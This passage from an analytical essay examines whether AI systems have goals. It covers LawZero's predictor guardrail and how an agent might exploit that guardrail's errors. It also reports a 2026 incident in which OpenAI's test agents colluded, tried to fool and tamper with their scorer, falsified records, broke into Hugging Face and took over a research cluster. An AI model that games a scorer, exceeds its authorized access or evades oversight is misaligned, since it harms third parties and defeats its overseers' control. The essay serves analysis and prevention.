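Fornasiere and colleagues call the accuracy of these "if you were to answer" predictions an open problem. The bank makes only one announcement on a given day, so nobody finds out what would have happened after a different one. Records from other banks help only if their depositors react in similar ways to this bank's. The Predictor's mistakes about announcements that the bank never made could therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

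Heitzig would also take the choice away from the scaffold, by reporting a range. In the simplest version, one end of the range is the probability without a forecast. The other is the number reached by announcing that probability, then announcing the probability that results, and so on. If people's reaction to a range always falls within their reactions to the individual numbers in it, the bank's range is 10% to 20% when the starting point is 20%, and 60% to 90% when it is 60%. A more even-handed version includes every fixed point, but it gives 10% to 90% in both cases, which is of little use to a depositor. Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence outcomes, since people consult them in order to act on them. Designers still have to choose a version of the range, but they can do so before they know which bank the question is about.

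### Is the difference only a label?

Fornasiere and colleagues use a chess engine as their example of a goal-directed system and a classifier as their example of one that isn't. The 2025 paper had drawn the same contrast, and a critic replied that one could train a program to classify chess moves by quality. If someone connects its top-rated move to a board, the program plays chess, and the only change to the program is that people now call its outputs moves.

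A version of Kenton and colleagues' causal test distinguishes a system that selects its outputs in order to win from a classifier trained on a fixed set of rated moves. Suppose the person at the board announces that they will always play the program's second choice. The first system would then put the best move second, while the classifier would still put it first. But if developers kept retraining the classifier on whether its games were won, it too would learn to put the best move second. So the difference lies in how training selects the outputs, which is what LawZero wants to control. The difference matters less to the opponent, who is just as sure to lose to a person playing the classifier's top choices.

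Other critics doubted that careful training can keep goals from forming inside a very capable network. One defender of the approach described a spectrum, from systems that learn by trying to raise a company's share price over several years to systems that developers score only on their immediate outputs. Dangerous agents seem much more likely to come from the first kind of training. A sceptic accepted the spectrum but noted that a less agentic method may need more computing power to reach the same ability, and that the extra computing could make the system more agentic. No one in the discussion had a way to measure the net effect.

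Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal would have to show up in the Explainer's reasoning or produce a long series of coordinated errors about harm, which brings the argument back to C and R. They concede that a network might encode beliefs that it can't express in words. Bengio claims only that, with enough data and computing power, people could trust whatever the Predictor states with high confidence, even though it might omit something it has worked out. This would be useful for a guardrail, which can block an action whenever the Predictor isn't confident that the action is safe.

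Another open question is whether a system that never acts can learn enough. A critic of the programme argued that data alone can't separate causes from correlations, so a Predictor that runs no experiments will always fall behind systems that do. Gwern similarly argued for letting programs choose their own data. LawZero answers that the dataset includes the results of other people's experiments, and that people or the scaffold can run new ones. If two theories fit the evidence equally well, the Predictor itself would average their predictions rather than try to run an experiment to decide between them.

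### An honest predictor inside an agent

The remaining objection, familiar from the debate about tool AI, is that people can use even perfectly honest answers to build an agent. For example, someone could ask which program would make a robot do a job, and then install that program.

LawZero doesn't dispute this. Bengio and colleagues write that a system containing a Predictor may be agentic even if the Predictor is not, and *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026) describes agentic extensions as part of the organization's current research. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, sketch how such an extension might work. An agent proposes a software patch, and the Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole. The system then follows human-written rules to install the patch, ask a person or hold it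 back. This keeps the goal in the scaffold around the Predictor, where people can read and change it.

This arrangement weakens the argument from coordination. The safety bound excludes scattered, honest mistakes, partly because serious harm seems to need many mistakes that fit together. An agent trying to get a plan approved can supply that coordination by searching for the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in a thousand, and an agent submits 5,000 variations. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%, even though the Predictor has no goal and has made only ordinary errors. Bengio acknowledged in his talk that LawZero will also have to design the agents so that they don't exploit weaknesses in the guardrail, and said he had plans for doing so. Limiting how many variations an agent may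 submit would help in the meantime.

Bengio and colleagues propose several experiments but report no results. In one, researchers would ask a question in two forms, "is X true?" and "did someone claim X?", and check that the answers differ where they should and stay the same when the questions are paraphrased or translated. In another, they would search for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar training error. Finding many would show that R is not small, but failing to find any would be only weak evidence that it is. Researchers could also retrain an existing language model on contextualized data and compare it with the original, although LawZero intends to train the real Predictor from scratch.

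*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a simple test for self-fulfilling forecasts. Researchers tell a model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. If the model keeps predicting simple experiments, it may be selecting forecasts that are easy to make true. Researchers could get a baseline by asking again after telling the model that nobody will read the answer.

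## How well each description predicts AI agents now in use

While LawZero tries to build a predictor without goals, larger companies are selling systems that pursue their customers' goals. OpenAI introduced personal agents called Dots in September 2026, and TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) describes each one as running continuously on its own cloud computer. In December OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). A Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through any account its user connects, without waiting for a request. Meta's rival product, Muse, can also access a user's email, logins and calendar (Parvez, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, 2026).

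AI systems are also finishing longer tasks. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model completes such tasks half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about one hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) points out that a time horizon tracks agency through behaviour, without requiring a definition of a goal. The trend therefore doesn't show whether these systems have anything like wants.

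### Whether long tasks require wants

Nate Soares's 2023 essay, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, answered people who said that language models had turned out not to want much, and that anyone who had expected agents should reconsider. Soares argued that the models of the time seemed to want little for the same reason that they were bad at long projects.

Nobody can plan a long project completely in advance, because unexpected obstacles come up. A system that switched to a new target at every obstacle would rarely reach the first one. So a system that succeeds must keep returning to some target whatever goes wrong, and Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense". People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it removed the oranges someone had put in it, went to find apples and plugged itself in. Soares makes no claim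 about feelings or inner states.

Longer tasks require a system to get past obstacles more reliably. Suppose that every hour of work brings one unforeseen obstacle, and that failing to get past any one of them ruins the task. A system that gets past half of all obstacles has a time horizon of one hour. To reach 27 hours, it has to get past about 97.5% of them, since 0.975²⁷ is about 0.5. If Soares is right, AI systems have also come to want things more as the time horizons METR measures have grown.

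Soares added that the target might not be the one the developers trained for or asked for. For example, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people invented birth control. He also warned that a system with a general skill at removing obstacles might treat anyone who tried to switch it off as an obstacle.

One commenter objected that a chess program plans very well but only overcomes obstacles within the game, and does nothing if its opponent tips over the board. The objection seems to expose a gap in the argument, because the danger depends both on how firmly a system keeps to its target and on how much of the world it will act on to reach it.

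Paul Christiano thought that Soares was using "want" in two senses. In the first, a model "wants" X if it adapts its advice to obstacles when someone asks how to get X, and that person can change what it "wants" by asking about Y instead. In the second, which arguments about danger depend on, people can't change the want or can't test for it. Other participants pointed out that a scaffold could take a model through a very long project by prompting it at each step for only the best next action. The loop as a whole would then keep working toward a target, though the model inside it had no lasting goal.

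If this reply is right, a goal supplied for each task is much less worrying than one that lasts. But a Dot that looks after someone's inbox has no final step, so its goal doesn't expire. The user can still change the goal, as long as the system treats a new instruction as a new goal and not as an obstacle to the old one.

A later review of the essay accepted the link between long tasks and wants but denied that it makes disaster inevitable. A system might want both to finish a project and to act with integrity, and it might put integrity first whenever the two conflict. Developers might also design the system's desire to finish so that it never makes deceiving them attractive, or they might keep people involved in the work and not build such systems at all.

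There is some evidence linking adaptability to success on long tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* compares agents' scores on simple tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability with their scores on SWE-bench, which asks models to repair faults in real software. An adaptability test based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. The results are preliminary, and better models tend to do better at nearly everything, so the correlations can't show that adaptability makes long tasks possible. They also don't contradict Christiano, who had already granted that a model can adapt while pursuing a target someone else has set.

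### Agents that were supposed to work alone

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to extract a hidden piece of text from a program by exploiting one particular weakness, and was told that any other method would fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and many of the tasks are impossible by the permitted method.

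One agent decided that its task was impossible, found that it could leave messages in a store of software packages that all the agents shared, and asked for ideas there. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were writing to each other in the store, and over the next few days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In 2019, Hjalmar Wijk had tried to describe the danger from AI without the word "agent". The 2026 findings fit his earlier definition of a malign failure, in which a model competently does something nobody wanted. But the paper repeatedly describes agents as believing, hoping and deciding.

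The agents soon worked out how to calculate the right answer to any task without doing the task. They wrongly concluded from a published paper about the test that the scorer would also check the record of their work and reject an answer obtained that way. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they had found the answer, but they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer or tamper with it. They looked for clues at Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and datasets, and about 700 agents took part in breaking into its systems.

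Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a log of more than 17,000 events. Someone with only that log might reasonably have guessed that the intruders wanted to steal the answers. OpenAI's records also contained the agents' written reasoning, so Wijk and colleagues could look for motives. They had an AI model tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment.

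| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Getting the target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons. The investigators didn't have time to check the tags closely, and they did their analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. About 7% of the agents had also falsified small parts of their own records while testing ways to fool the scorer. The individual counts could therefore be wrong, but the gap between 97 and 25 is probably too large to be the result of tagging errors.

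### Where the goal came from

Levine writes that hundreds of agents adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking the site, and that no human gave them this goal. OpenAI likewise lists agents adopting one another's goals as one of four patterns behind the incident, along with cheating to earn reward, persisting at tasks that seem impossible, and communicating without authorization.

Levine is right that no human supplied the plan. One agent found working login details and later a way in, and hundreds of others followed. But only a quarter of the tagged agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, while nearly all hoped to learn about the scorer. Most of them seem to have adopted the attack as a means to the passing score they were already pursuing.

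One leading coordinator's behaviour supports this reading. It had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs that the agents were supposed to exploit. When the agents it sent to check found no connection, it appeared to lose interest in the attack. This resembles the experiment in which a mouse stops caring about its position once position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese.

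Describing the agents in terms of goals and beliefs therefore predicts much of what they did, including the wasted effort. The agents kept working after they had answers that would have passed. Someone who knew that they wanted to pass and wrongly expected the scorer to read their records would have predicted this, whereas someone who knew only how the scorer worked would have expected them to submit and stop.

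Soares's claims also fit these results fairly well. The instructions allowed only one method, and the agents treated that rule as something to get around. His second claim fits too, since the agents pursued a pass from the scorer rather than the honest solution the instructions asked for. The table also shows the usual interest in resources, with 66 of the 100 agents looking for infrastructure or login details that might be useful later.

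His warning about people as obstacles has less support. The agents often planned how to evade automatic security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs of plans to deceive people. When Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents, some noted that their access had stopped working and waited. Others had turned back to OpenAI's network, where they gained control of a research cluster on July 19.

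An account that gives each agent only the goal of passing its own task leaves out important behavior. Many agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs. One agent with a large budget left considered submitting early so that the others could learn about the scorer. It reasoned that its own prospects were probably near zero already and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." The agent model predicts this kind of calculation, but the benefit went to the other agents.

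One could instead treat the whole group as the agent. The agents sometimes wrote of a "swarm" or "collective", and together they achieved things that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability could not have, even if it ran for a very long time. But OpenAI found that members got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. The group was goal-directed in searching for a way past the scorer, but much less so in coordinating its members.

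The incident also complicates the distinction between a goal for one task and a lasting goal. OpenAI supplied each goal for a single task, and every agent ran for a limited time. When the agent that started the message board ran low on budget, it sent its notes to a newer agent with the same task and far more budget left. The newer agent then directed much of the research into cheating. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that could be traced back to it. The project could therefore outlast the agents that began it without any agent needing a lasting goal.

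### Agents with scruples

The persona selection model, which predicts a chatbot's behaviour from what its usual character would do, highlights different behaviour in the record. The agents often wrote that their own actions were out of bounds. One noticed that another agent had uploaded malicious files and decided to stay away. Another wanted to email a researcher for access to a private dataset and asked the board for consent. A different agent refused on ethical grounds, and the agent that had asked obeyed.

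Most scruples had less effect. One agent noted that attacking an outside company went beyond its task but continued, giving as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Another stopped before running unauthorized code at Hugging Face, then took it as permission when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, more than 90% took part in the attack.

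This behavior looks more like people going along with a crowd than a machine calculating without regard to right and wrong. A model that has learned to continue human writing might well produce it. The refusals also indicate that a desire to act with integrity can sometimes override a desire to finish the job, as some have hoped, but here it usually did not.

Training may have made the Assistant's character worse. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced them. If rewarded cheating is evidence about the Assistant's character, we would expect that character to be a cheat, and by analogy with the models trained on insecure code, we might also expect broader malice. The agents' objections to deceiving a researcher, and their apparent lack of interest in deceiving people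 generally, don't fit broader malice very well. But the investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model breaks into the surrounding infrastructure during these tasks. The tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the scaffold and hidden instructions used for ordinary ChatGPT users. This supports Christiano's view that people can change what such a system pursues by changing what they tell it. It also fits the idea that opening text helps determine the character. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the scaffold together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

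The persona description is weakest at predicting how many agents will act a certain way. The same model, with similar instructions, produced hundreds of agents that joined the attack and a few that refused. Nobody could have predicted a figure of 700 from the idea that the conversation brings out different characters, though one can say afterwards that it did. Asking the agents about their principles beforehand wouldn't have helped much either, since many expressed good ones during the attack.

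### The conditions that kept producing it

A process-level description starts with the tasks. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The agents rarely gave up, and those that used the most reasoning contributed most to the incident.

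More than one agent came up with the idea of a message board. OpenAI traces the first such note to a training run in May. In early July, its security team rebuilt the software store after an outage and accidentally erased the board. New agents had set up another by July 8, and a few hours later the agent with the impossible task started the main one without knowing about theirs. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of training in which it had allowed some agents to work together.

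This is very close to what Critch meant by a robust agent-agnostic process. Different agents filled the same roles at different times, and removing the founder would probably have changed little. But the process could not survive the loss of many agents at once. Early on July 12, a large share of them stopped running together, including the main coordinators of the attack, and activity fell sharply.

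The description is most useful for prevention. OpenAI is now training models to recognize a broken task and stop, and it has tightened the isolation of its test systems. It had not been monitoring the agents' reasoning in these tests, but it estimates that the monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. None of these measures requires knowing which agent will misbehave. Monitoring does require readable reasoning, though, and Levine notes that newer models can increasingly reason without writing it down.

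Nothing in the process pointed to Hugging Face in particular. Predicting that would have required knowing what the agents believed about the scorer and where they thought they might learn more. The process also doesn't explain why one agent refused permission for an email while other agents were stealing passwords.

Drexler's account of services fits the design of the test better than its outcome. Every agent had a bounded task and budget, so by his account it should have had little use for other people's computers. But his argument also relied on penalties for side effects and computation. In this test the budgets were large, and an agent with an impossible task had no acceptable way to report that it was stuck.

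### Agency as a basic unit of computing

In October 2026, Foster proposed that computer scientists treat agency as a basic concept, and his argument offers a way to apply some of these lessons in engineering. It rests on a distinction between executing a policy and generating one. A Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of computers in a chosen condition, acts without supervision but follows corrective steps that a developer wrote beforehand. An agent built on a language model works out its steps after it receives the goal, using tools that nobody has fully modelled for it.

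An operating system can limit how much memory a process uses and can end it. But the concept of a process does not cover what the process is for, what authority goes with that purpose, or whether the process is worth continuing. In July, agents that already had the right answer kept working for days. A system that tracked only running programs would have had no basis for flagging this as unusual.

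The incident contains examples of all three recurring failures that Foster identifies in agentic systems. Agents can use resources without restraint, as they did when their activity brought down the software store on July 4. Text they read can redirect them, as the message "GO" did. They can run continuously without anyone understanding what they are doing. Foster wants computer scientists to develop budgets tied to goals, contracts about behaviour, better ways to allocate people's limited attention, and new treatments of correctness, negotiation and memory.

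The programme is sensible, but saying that an agent pursues a goal oversimplifies what happened in July. Agents passed goals to one another, and a project could continue after the agent that started it had stopped. Tracking authority may be easier than tracking goals. The agent that told the hesitant agent to go ahead had no right to give permission, whatever the hesitant agent wanted. A system that recorded who could authorize each action might have blocked the next step.
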